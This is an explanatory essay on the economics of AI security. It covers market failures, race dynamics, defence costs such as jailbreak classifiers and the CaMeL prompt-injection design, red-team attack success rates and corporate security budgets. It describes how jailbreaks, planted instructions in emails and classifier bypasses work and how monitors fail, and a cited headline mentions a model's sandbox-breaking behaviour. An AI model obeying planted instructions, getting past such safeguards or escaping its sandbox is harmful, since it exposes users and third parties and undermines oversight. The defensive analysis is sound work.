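Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality in thousands of dollars, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of $1,000, however, owners will sell only cars whose quality is below 1. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth $750 to a buyer, so buyers who can't tell the cars apart won't buy. If the price falls, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the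 price, so no car sells at any price.

Anderson used this argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones, and it applies to AI products too. Suppose the filter that was worth $50,000 a year to the retailer costs a vendor of help agents $30,000 to build in. If the retailer could check that the filter worked, both sides would gain from including it. If the retailer can't check, a vendor that leaves the filter out can make the same promises, charge the same price and keep the $30,000. Even if half of all vendors included the filter, the retailer would pay at most $25,000 extra for an agent whose security it couldn't judge, and the careful vendors would lose at least $5,000 on each filter.

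Akerlof's result requires sellers to know more than buyers, as AI developers often do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. But the report also finds that tests before launch predict real behaviour poorly, so a developer may not know how secure its own product is. Akerlof found that trade survives when both sides are equally ignorant. Equal ignorance would therefore keep AI products on sale, but it wouldn't lead buyers to pay more for secure ones.

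Akerlof lists ways that markets cope with hidden quality: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which customers can abandon after a bad experience; and licences, such as those doctors hold. Independent testing can also help, but Anderson thought its value depended heavily on who paid for it. Under the Orange Book scheme, the American government tested products that it meant to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor hires a commercial laboratory, and so has a reason to look for the least demanding one. A security report that an AI vendor commissions for its own sales team has the same weakness.

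Brand names are a less reliable guide to quality than they could be because managers often buy from a big supplier, even when they know its product is inferior, to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Published incidents may also mislead buyers. Takshashila's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a 2025 post from an Indian think tank, argues that a company that discloses misuse of its product risks its valuation and reputation, while competitors that stay silent go unpunished. The post offers no data, but the logic is sound if buyers count only the incidents they hear about, because the most open company would then look the least secure.

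### A model provider and the firms that rent from it

Most companies that deploy AI rent the model, so they depend on a supplier's spending as well as their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian institute INSAIT models one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on the same model. The paper covers safety in general and fairly minor errors, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and includes no attackers or catastrophes. However, its equation for the cost of accidents has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions.

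The provider moves first and decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee for access. Each firm can add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, through penalties or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

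The safety level of the finished product is k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own safety investment and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the provider's contribution because general training fits a travel agency's business less well than the agency's own data does. The cost a remains however much anyone invests, b is the cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly training reduces it.

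Each firm aims for the safety level that maximizes its own profit and buys whatever the provider has not already supplied. The target is (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of the firm's own investment and A is the profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises by one. Competition raises A because a firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but only a transfer within the industry.

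The size of this effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. With four firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, half of the profit that one firm gains by cutting its costs comes out of its rivals' profits. If β = 1, each firm chooses a safety level 41% above the one that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The firms' chosen level is still about 6% below the best level when customers' benefits from cheaper products are also counted, so the firms overinvest only from their owners' point of view.

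Adding competitors can lower the safety level each firm chooses, because each firm sells less and so gains less from reducing the cost of each sale. In the example, each firm would choose a safety level about 24% lower with ten firms than with four.

The provider pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, and the firms don't have to reimburse it. The fee depends on how much the model is worth to each firm at that point. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider pays the whole cost of an improvement and collects half of the benefit. With a flat subscription fee and ρ = 0.5, it invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would gain if they all paid the provider to do more, but each firm bargains alone, and one that paid extra would also be buying safety for its rivals.

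As long as the firms add training of their own, this underinvestment does not make the finished products less safe, because each firm makes up the shortfall and reaches the same target. It does waste money, since four firms each pay to fix a weakness that the provider could have fixed once. The provider can also invest too much. If it does so much that the firms add nothing, its fee reflects how much each firm wants an advantage over its rivals, and in a very competitive market this can push its investment above the level that is best for the industry.

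Tsoy then adds minimum standards and assumes regulators can enforce them perfectly. A minimum for the finished product has no effect if it is below the level firms already choose. If the minimum is higher, firms raise their investment to meet it, and the provider invests at least as much as before. The extra investment reduces profits, and firms may give up on the technology if the minimum is too strict.

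A minimum for the provider's model, by contrast, leads the provider to invest more and the firms to invest less. A moderate minimum raises the industry's total profit because it removes some of the duplicated work. But it lowers the provider's own profit, and could drive the provider out of the market if set too high. The finished products become safer only once the provider's contribution alone exceeds what the firms were aiming for. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, in which weak safety rules can reduce investment. Whether minimum standards can backfire seems to depend on how a model treats bargaining and competition.

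In Tsoy's model, dividing the existing costs of accidents between the provider and the firms changes only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to the firms. The bargaining problem should also arise in security, since it depends on who pays for an improvement and who benefits. A provider that makes its AI model more resistant to prompt injection helps every deployer but collects only part of the value. In security, however, firms may not be able to make up the difference as they do in Tsoy's model. A retailer can restrict what its agent can reach, but it usually can't retrain a rented model to ignore planted text.

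Safety training makes accidents rarer at a fairly predictable rate, but an attacker looks for whatever weakness remains and may move from a well-protected firm to its rival. Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which is hard to accept for security controls that block harmless requests or slow an agent down. In Tsoy's model, firms invest only because accidents cost them money. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, b and the target are both small, even under strong competition.

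### The race to market

None of these models accounts for time, but much of the cost of security comes from delay. Anderson explained why delay can be so expensive in software. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and is hard to replace. Markets like this tend to end up dominated by one company, so entering early matters more than getting everything right. Anderson therefore considered the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

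A company in this position also has to attract developers to write programs for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain why so many Windows NT programs ran with full administrator privileges. Makers of AI agents have a similar incentive to keep security loose, since an agent that connects to everything with few permission checks is easier to build on and to sell.

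Anderson's conditions only partly apply to AI. Training a leading model is expensive, but each answer also uses computing power, so the cost of producing one more is not close to zero. Switching models can be as simple as sending requests to another provider, or it can require rebuilding years of work that depends on the old model.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which explicitly includes security. When being first is worth more than being second, a company that cuts its testing improves its position and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to cut testing too. If all of them do, they end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products.

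Suppose two developers can each spend an extra month on security testing or skip it. If they make the same choice, each earns $100 million. If only one skips, it earns $120 million and the other earns $70 million. Skipping also increases a developer's expected losses from breaches.

- If that amount is $10 million, skipping is better whatever the rival does. Both skip and earn $90 million, although both would have earned $100 million by testing.
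- If it is $25 million, a developer does better to test if its rival tests and to skip if its rival skips, so either outcome can last.
- If it is more than $30 million, testing is better whatever the rival does.

Developers weigh only their own losses when deciding whether to race. If breaches cost society $50 million but $40 million of that fell on other people, the developers might still race.

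The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that delaying a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It cites Askell and colleagues and a mathematical analysis of an idealised race, so the warning rests on theory, not on measured losses of market share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes another theoretical model, published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, in which firms cut safety to improve their chances of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same.

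Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the contest for first place from the effect of each company bearing only part of the danger. The paper is about loss of control over very advanced AI, not security budgets. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest as the first step closes more than 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between the two cases if that probability is 75% at full speed, and 69% of the gap if it is 25%.

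Those percentages shrink if the externality is accounted for first. They also depend on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan chose so that the companies in the model would put half of their computing power into research. The result therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, but doesn't measure its actual strength. Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because rivals slow down only partly.

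There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This resembles the middle case in the example, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. Unlike companies, however, the participants didn't answer to shareholders or customers.

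Companies that might not survive have an additional reason to hurry. A company that expects to run out of money next year gains little from protecting itself against a breach the year after. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups probably feel this pressure to hurry despite their high valuations, and that it reduces their precautions against rare disasters further below the efficient level.

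### When customers reward security

The reply to the race argument is that insecure products lose customers. Askell and colleagues present this reply, then explain why it may be weak for AI. If buyers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years will also protect its reputation. In the example of the two developers, this amounts to raising the cost of skipping the test from $10 million to $25 million or more. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* said that damage to trust might even outweigh the short-term pressure to compete, but noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

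Being first may not be worth much. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their own analysis looks at pessimistic scenarios. They argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them.

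The race argument therefore holds when an early lead lasts, competitors are close behind, security work causes delays that extra spending can't prevent, and most of the damage from a breach falls on others or comes much later. Not all security work causes such delays. A developer can hire more guards for its model weights without postponing a launch, but testing a new agent against attack may well postpone it.

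Reputation protects customers only if they find out about breaches, blame the right company and can leave. They must also be the ones harmed, because a retailer's shoppers won't necessarily go elsewhere over harm to strangers. Businesses that rent a model through a standard connection may be well placed to punish a careless provider, but people who use the help agent on a shop's website usually don't know which company made the model.

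Switching costs matter to both arguments. If customers find it hard to leave, an early lead is more valuable and a breach drives away fewer of the leader's customers. A company's incentive to launch before its product is secure should therefore be strongest where customers expect to build their business around whichever AI system they choose first.

### Agents that nobody checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the problem will grow as AI agents take on more work. Cheaper computing keeps lowering the cost of having an agent do a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and attention. Agents can therefore do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check. At some point, it becomes rational for a company to deploy unchecked agents, because the company keeps the gains while the risk of bad output spreads through the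 economy. They call this unpriced risk a "Trojan Horse" externality. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots.

This theory concerns output that fails to match what people wanted, and it does not model attackers. But a planted instruction can also go unnoticed when nobody checks an action. The model of human review in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates how much the missing price could matter. The company in that model reviews about 92% of its agent's actions when it bears all 80 cents of expected harm from each unreviewed action, but would review only about 22% if 50 of those cents fell on other people.

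## Experiments on what defences cost and how much protection they give

The review costs in that example are invented, as are most numbers in the economic models. Experiments can replace some of these numbers with measurements. Researchers run an AI system with and without a defence and count how many attacks succeed each way. They also measure how much computing the defence adds, how many harmless requests it blocks and how many tasks the system no longer finishes. Many of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has an interest in showing that its protection is effective and has few drawbacks.

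### Classifiers that block jailbreaks

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured the cost of protecting a model against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They trained two classifiers, smaller AI models that judge whether a text is harmful. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the main model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway. The team generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

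The team then invited 405 people to break a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype blocked many more harmless requests than later versions, so the team trained a more practical one and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. These figures are for the later version, not the prototype that people tested for 3,000 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in one of its contests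 found one universal jailbreak against the early classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that greatly reduces the computation needed for protection by checking most traffic with very little extra processing. A language model produces a large set of internal numbers as it writes, and normally discards them. The system uses a simple formula, called a probe, to turn those numbers into a suspicion score. It sends the most suspicious traffic, about 5.5%, to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. The probe can be overcautious without annoying users, because the exchanges it flags are only checked again.

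The team compared this system with three others. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, with the 2025 design as 100 | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
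| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute seems well supported. If the 2025 design increased compute by 23.7%, a system that needs 3.5% of that extra compute would add about 0.8%, and Anthropic estimates an increase of roughly 1% for traffic on its Claude Opus 4 model.

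The evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in the cheapest system in 198,000 attempts. If serious flaws were as common in it as in the 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Results also depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak against the system that combines a cheap classifier with an expensive one, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

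Anthropic advertises a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but a rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from better training and tuning of the old design. The 0.05% also counts everything the system flagged, including any genuine attempts at misuse. Anthropic measured it during a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system normally monitors real traffic without blocking anything. A company can use the result to estimate how often customers would meet a refusal, but not how they would respond.

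### The overheads in money

Suppose an AI service has revenue of $200 million a year and spends $100 million on computing. The service is hypothetical, but the percentages are the ones Anthropic reported. Suppose also that every refused request is harmless and that the service loses each one's share of revenue.

| Illustrative yearly cost | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $23.7 million (23.7%) | $1.0 million (about 1%) |
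| Revenue lost to false refusals | $0.76 million (0.38%) | $0.10 million (0.05%) |
| Total | $24.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 12.2% | 0.55% |

Suppose the service expects to lose $5 million a year to jailbreaks and the classifiers prevent 95% of that loss, which makes them worth $4.75 million a year. The service should then turn down the 2025 classifiers and buy the 2026 ones, even though its managers care no more about security than before. The 2025 classifiers pay for themselves only if the service's own expected loss is above about $26 million a year, while the 2026 classifiers do so above about $1.2 million.

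The 95% comes from Anthropic's tests, in which the early classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It measures the reduction in successful attacks, but a company needs to know the reduction in losses. The attacks that still get through could cause the largest losses, since skilled attackers probably have more ambitious aims than casual ones. No classifier experiment measures losses, so the $5 million figure has to come from another source.

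The revenue figures are also uncertain, because a customer who gets one absurd refusal might ignore it or cancel a subscription. For refusals to cost as much as the extra computing, each would have to cost about 31 times the request's share of revenue with the 2025 classifiers, but only ten times with the 2026 classifiers. Now that the computing is cheap, customers' reactions could easily account for more of the total cost.

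Research of this kind costs about the same whether a company serves a thousand customers or a hundred million, but the savings grow with traffic. The illustrative service saves $23 million a year, which would pay for many researchers. A service one hundredth the size would save $230,000 and would do better to copy someone else's method. Large developers therefore have the strongest reason to make protection cheaper, and smaller companies benefit when large developers publish their methods.

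### Paying in false refusals to launch sooner

A company can also choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it made this margin much larger for the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 than for any earlier launch. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that blocking affected under 5% of sessions on average. That is not directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because one session can contain many requests. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so customers still got an answer.

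The rate was far higher for some users. The blogger seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. The sample is small and the classifier may have changed since, but a product with an average rate under 5% can still hardly work for a chemistry student.

Fixing a vulnerability can increase false alarms. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic judged the bypass minor because much weaker models could produce the same results, so programmers put up with more false alarms for a modest gain in protection.

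Anthropic later eliminated many of those false refusals. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology classifier's rules and retraining it in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

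If that is right, much of the earlier blocking let Anthropic release the model sooner but gave no lasting protection. Anthropic says that perfecting the biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Suppose a new model would add 20%, or $40 million a year, to the illustrative service's revenue. Each week of delay then costs about $770,000, and two weeks cost more than running the 2026 classifiers for a year. A company facing those costs will launch with a blunt safeguard and refine it later, provided that its customers tolerate the refusals. It could also launch with a weak safeguard and refine that later, which would inconvenience customers less but expose outsiders to more harm.

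### Separating instructions from data in AI agents

Prompt injection needs a different kind of defence, because the attacker is usually not the user. One such defence, CaMeL (2025), uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program listing the steps. The reading model handles untrusted text but cannot use any tools.

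At the retailer, an employee might ask the agent to answer today's emails about late parcels. The planning model would write a program that fetches the emails, looks up each order and replies to the sender. The reading model would pick the order number out of each email. A sender who asked for another customer's records could not add a step to the program but could still supply a false order number, so CaMeL also lets a company set rules about which data may go where.

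Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested the design on teams of agents, in which a lead agent hands work to specialists (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). They ran each of five models on 949 attacked tasks covering office work, banking, chat and travel. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL on each agent and on messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
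| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Protecting the messages as well lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for those two models.

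Most of the failures happened because a CaMeL agent sets its plan in advance. An ordinary agent that discovers a parcel went to the wrong depot can decide to contact the depot, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that. The researchers also had to document exactly what every tool returns before the design worked reasonably well, a one-off job that a company would have to pay for. They switched off the optional rules about data, so a company that turned those rules on might see more tasks fail.

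If each percentage point of lost tasks cost the illustrative service 1% of its revenue, using CaMeL on every agent would cost $43 million a year at the average loss and $27 million with the strongest models. Both figures exceed the total cost of the 2025 classifiers. A company could reduce the cost by using CaMeL only where an agent handles both untrusted text and something worth stealing, or by passing failed tasks to a person.

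The models that lose the least from CaMeL also seem to need it least. Without it, attacks on the two strongest models succeeded 1.5% of the time or never. A manager who relied on these rates alone would buy a strong model and skip CaMeL, overlooking its main attraction, which is that its protection doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is. The rates come from a fixed collection of attacks, so they don't measure protection against attacks outside that collection.

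Cheaper defences against prompt injection also differ in how they affect an agent's work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o agents finished 60.9% of their tasks while under attack. Adding a detector for planted instructions cut this to 32.0%, while repeating the user's request raised it to 69.9%. These figures measure only task completion, and an agent can finish its task while also obeying the attacker. Some of the failures also resulted from the design of the test. In one case, the planted text had replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent could not have finished the task with any defence.

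### Attack success with and without safeguards

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card that reports how the model did in tests. The best of these tests give the attacker many attempts and let it adapt to what failed. In one such test of web browsing, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic found that 8.0% of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 with no added safeguards, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with its improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

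The older safeguards gave Opus 4.5 very little protection. A customer who knew only that the browser had safeguards could not have known whether they stopped 5% of attacks or 80%.

Protection also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

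Later models did much better. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Attacks on Muse Spark, the best model from another company in that comparison, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

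Attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Opus 5 with fifteen attempts as with one. It is therefore worthwhile for the retailer, whose help agent reads email from anyone, to block a sender after a few suspicious messages. This limit costs very little and doesn't require a better model, though an attacker with many addresses could get around it.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. If the trials were independent, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand successful attacks per million exposures to planted text.

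### How many hours it takes an expert

Safeguards can also be measured by the work needed to defeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists attack models from several developers, so its results don't rely on companies assessing their own models. Its red team lead, Xander Davies, reported in late 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar increase, with a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

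The newer result is in the same range. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This does not show that progress has stopped, because the model and the subject may both differ from those in the earlier tests.

Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so a company can't assume that the most capable model is also the safest. He attributes the gains in resistance to engineering effort. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers focus on the harms that worry them most. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

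At an illustrative $200 an hour, the increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours raises the cost of a jailbreak from $33 to $1,400. That would put off most people who are merely curious, but would do little to deter a gang that expected to earn $100,000. In Majumdar and Chavan's model of discovery and repair, such an attacker would keep searching.

The hours the Institute's team spent are also a poor guide to how long criminals would need. The team is expert and has its own software, so an ordinary criminal working alone might take much longer. But whoever finds a jailbreak can sell or publish it, and the next user then needs minutes. The harm depends largely on how many people use a method before the developer notices, but the tests measure only how long it takes to discover one.

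### What a buyer can learn from a test score

GPT-5.5's measured resistance to attack depends heavily on the test. In the experiment on CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on the unprotected model succeeded. In the comparison that Schneier quotes, attackers got through to the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. The tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts, so their results don't contradict each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean the model is immune, and note that adaptive attackers in a large contest got past every leading model included.

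Sellers have an incentive to quote the zero. They can also train a filter on the attacks in a well-known public test and report an excellent score on them, without making the product much harder for a new attacker to fool. A seller that spent ten times as much on a defence that holds up against new attacks might report the same score. Buyers comparing scores then could not tell which product was safer, the problem Akerlof described.

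Published scores can go out of date without notice. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a test of Fable 5 with its classifiers on measures a system that can change, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. With the classifiers off, the test measures a product the public can't buy. A useful score would therefore state the date, the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt and how many harmless requests the same settings blocked. The last figure is needed because a system could get a perfect security score by refusing everything.

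A count of jailbreaks also gives trivial and disastrous ones equal weight. When it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works for many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

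## Surveys of how companies set security budgets

Experiments can measure what a defence costs and how well it works, but not whether companies pay for it. Researchers find that out by surveying companies, usually through their security chiefs. Most of these surveys cover security as a whole, because few companies track spending on AI security separately.

### What companies spend

RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports the answers of 201 security chiefs surveyed in December 2025. RH-ISAC is an association through which retailers, restaurants and hotels share information about attacks. On average, the security chiefs put security spending at 0.75% of revenue, up from 0.57% a year earlier, and at 5.8% of the IT budget, up from 5.7%. Total IT spending was 3.9% of revenue.

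These averages are inconsistent. If security takes 5.8% of the IT budget and IT takes 3.9% of revenue, security takes about 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the 0.75% that the same people reported. RH-ISAC suspects that some people estimated their answers. Its averages for IT also leave out every company that chose "more than 10%", because that range has no midpoint. Counting those companies at 12% would raise the calculated figure only to about 0.32%. More than half of the security chiefs put security spending at 0% to 0.5% of revenue, the lowest range, so the typical company probably spends well under 0.75%.

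The sample may also make the industry look better than it is. RH-ISAC invited 300 nonmember companies, and only eight answered. The other 193 respondents had joined an association devoted to security, which suggests that they care about it more than most companies do.

A company that bases its security budget on its peers' spending will get a different answer depending on which peers it picks. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports that 587 security chiefs surveyed by IANS in 2025 put security at 10.9% of IT spending. A retailer at 8% would be above average in RH-ISAC's survey but well below average in the IANS survey. Budgets also vary with company size. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports that IANS found budgets of about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less, and more than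 $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. That is at least 1% of revenue for the small companies but could be as little as 0.3% for a company just over the $10 billion line.

Some survey totals leave out salaries, the largest expense. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), from a company that promotes security testing, puts average security spending, excluding salaries, at $2.48 million a year among 300 American companies with at least 3,000 employees. Staff accounts for 32% of the average budget in RH-ISAC's survey.

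### Flat budgets and rising budgets

Surveys from the same twelve months disagree on whether security budgets are growing. IANS produces its yearly benchmark with Artico Search, a recruitment firm, and Infosecurity Magazine describes the 2026 edition. Two consultancies also produced surveys, PwC with *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), published in October, and BCG. *From Adoption to Accountability* is by Exabeam, which sells AI and automation to security departments.

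| Survey | Who answered | Budgets rising |
|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico benchmark | 500 American security executives | 45% (55% kept them flat or cut them) |
| RH-ISAC | 201 security chiefs, mostly members | 54% expected a rise |
| Pentera | 300 executives at large American companies | 66% expected a rise, excluding salaries |
| BCG | About 300 security leaders worldwide | Over 80% |
| PwC | Security and finance leaders, out of 3,934 executives in 71 countries | 84% expected a rise |
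| Exabeam | 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries | 95% |

Timing explains little of the difference between these surveys, because RH-ISAC, Pentera and Exabeam all collected their answers in December 2025. Geography doesn't explain it either, since 98% of Exabeam's American respondents expected a bigger budget, compared with 66% of Pentera's. Exabeam also reports that 74% of all its respondents expected a rise of at least 10%. ETR (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders for a report published in March, and only 26% planned a rise that large, down from 40% in 2024.

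The choice of respondents and the sponsor's interest could also affect the results. Exabeam gains if buyers believe that other companies are spending more, though this doesn't prove that it skewed the result. IANS also has an interest because it sells advice to security chiefs, who have reason to describe their budgets as tight when they negotiate for more.

Executives who expect a budget increase also may not get one. In PwC's survey, 84% expected growth, up from 78% a year earlier, yet PwC describes the past few years as a period of relatively flat budgets. If three-quarters of executives expect growth even in lean years, the 84% figure may reflect their optimism more than next year's spending. The IANS benchmark is probably a better guide to past changes, since IANS asks security executives whether their budgets rose.

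Jones reports that security spending in the IANS survey rose 5% on average, but the median company had no growth. If 5% is a simple average across companies, the 45% of companies whose budgets grew must have raised them by about 11% or more. Hildreth (2025) reports in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* that the previous year's average was 4%, the lowest in five years. BCG puts growth in 2025 at 12%, three times that rate.

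### Whether the new money protects AI

In the IANS benchmark, 69% of security executives named AI as a priority for new money. They may have meant buying AI, protecting it or both, and news reports differ on what the category contains. Infosecurity Magazine lists automation of security operations (51%) and improvements to identity management (39%), which controls who can log in to what, as separate categories that also involve AI. Jones describes both as areas of AI spending.

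Exabeam's clearer wording shows that its survey has little to do with protecting AI. The most common reason for a changing budget, chosen by 44%, was the adoption of AI and automation in security operations, which means using AI for defence. Another 32% chose the spread of AI across the business, which might include protecting it. Protecting AI systems from attack was not among the ten listed reasons.

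PwC asked separately about two influences on spending priorities: 45% of respondents chose securing AI and autonomous agents, and 46% chose defending against attackers who use AI. PwC's headline figure, that 58% of security leaders rank AI among their top budget priorities, combines protecting AI with using it. The most direct evidence of concern about deployed AI comes from a question about preparedness. According to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, half of the security and technology executives ranked attacks on AI systems among the five threats they were least ready for. Cloud threats came second, at 40%. However, executives can worry about a threat without spending much on it.

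ETR found that 59% of organisations planned to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI, a larger share than for any other category of security. But only 3% had broadly deployed controls made for AI agents in production, and one in five had no such controls.

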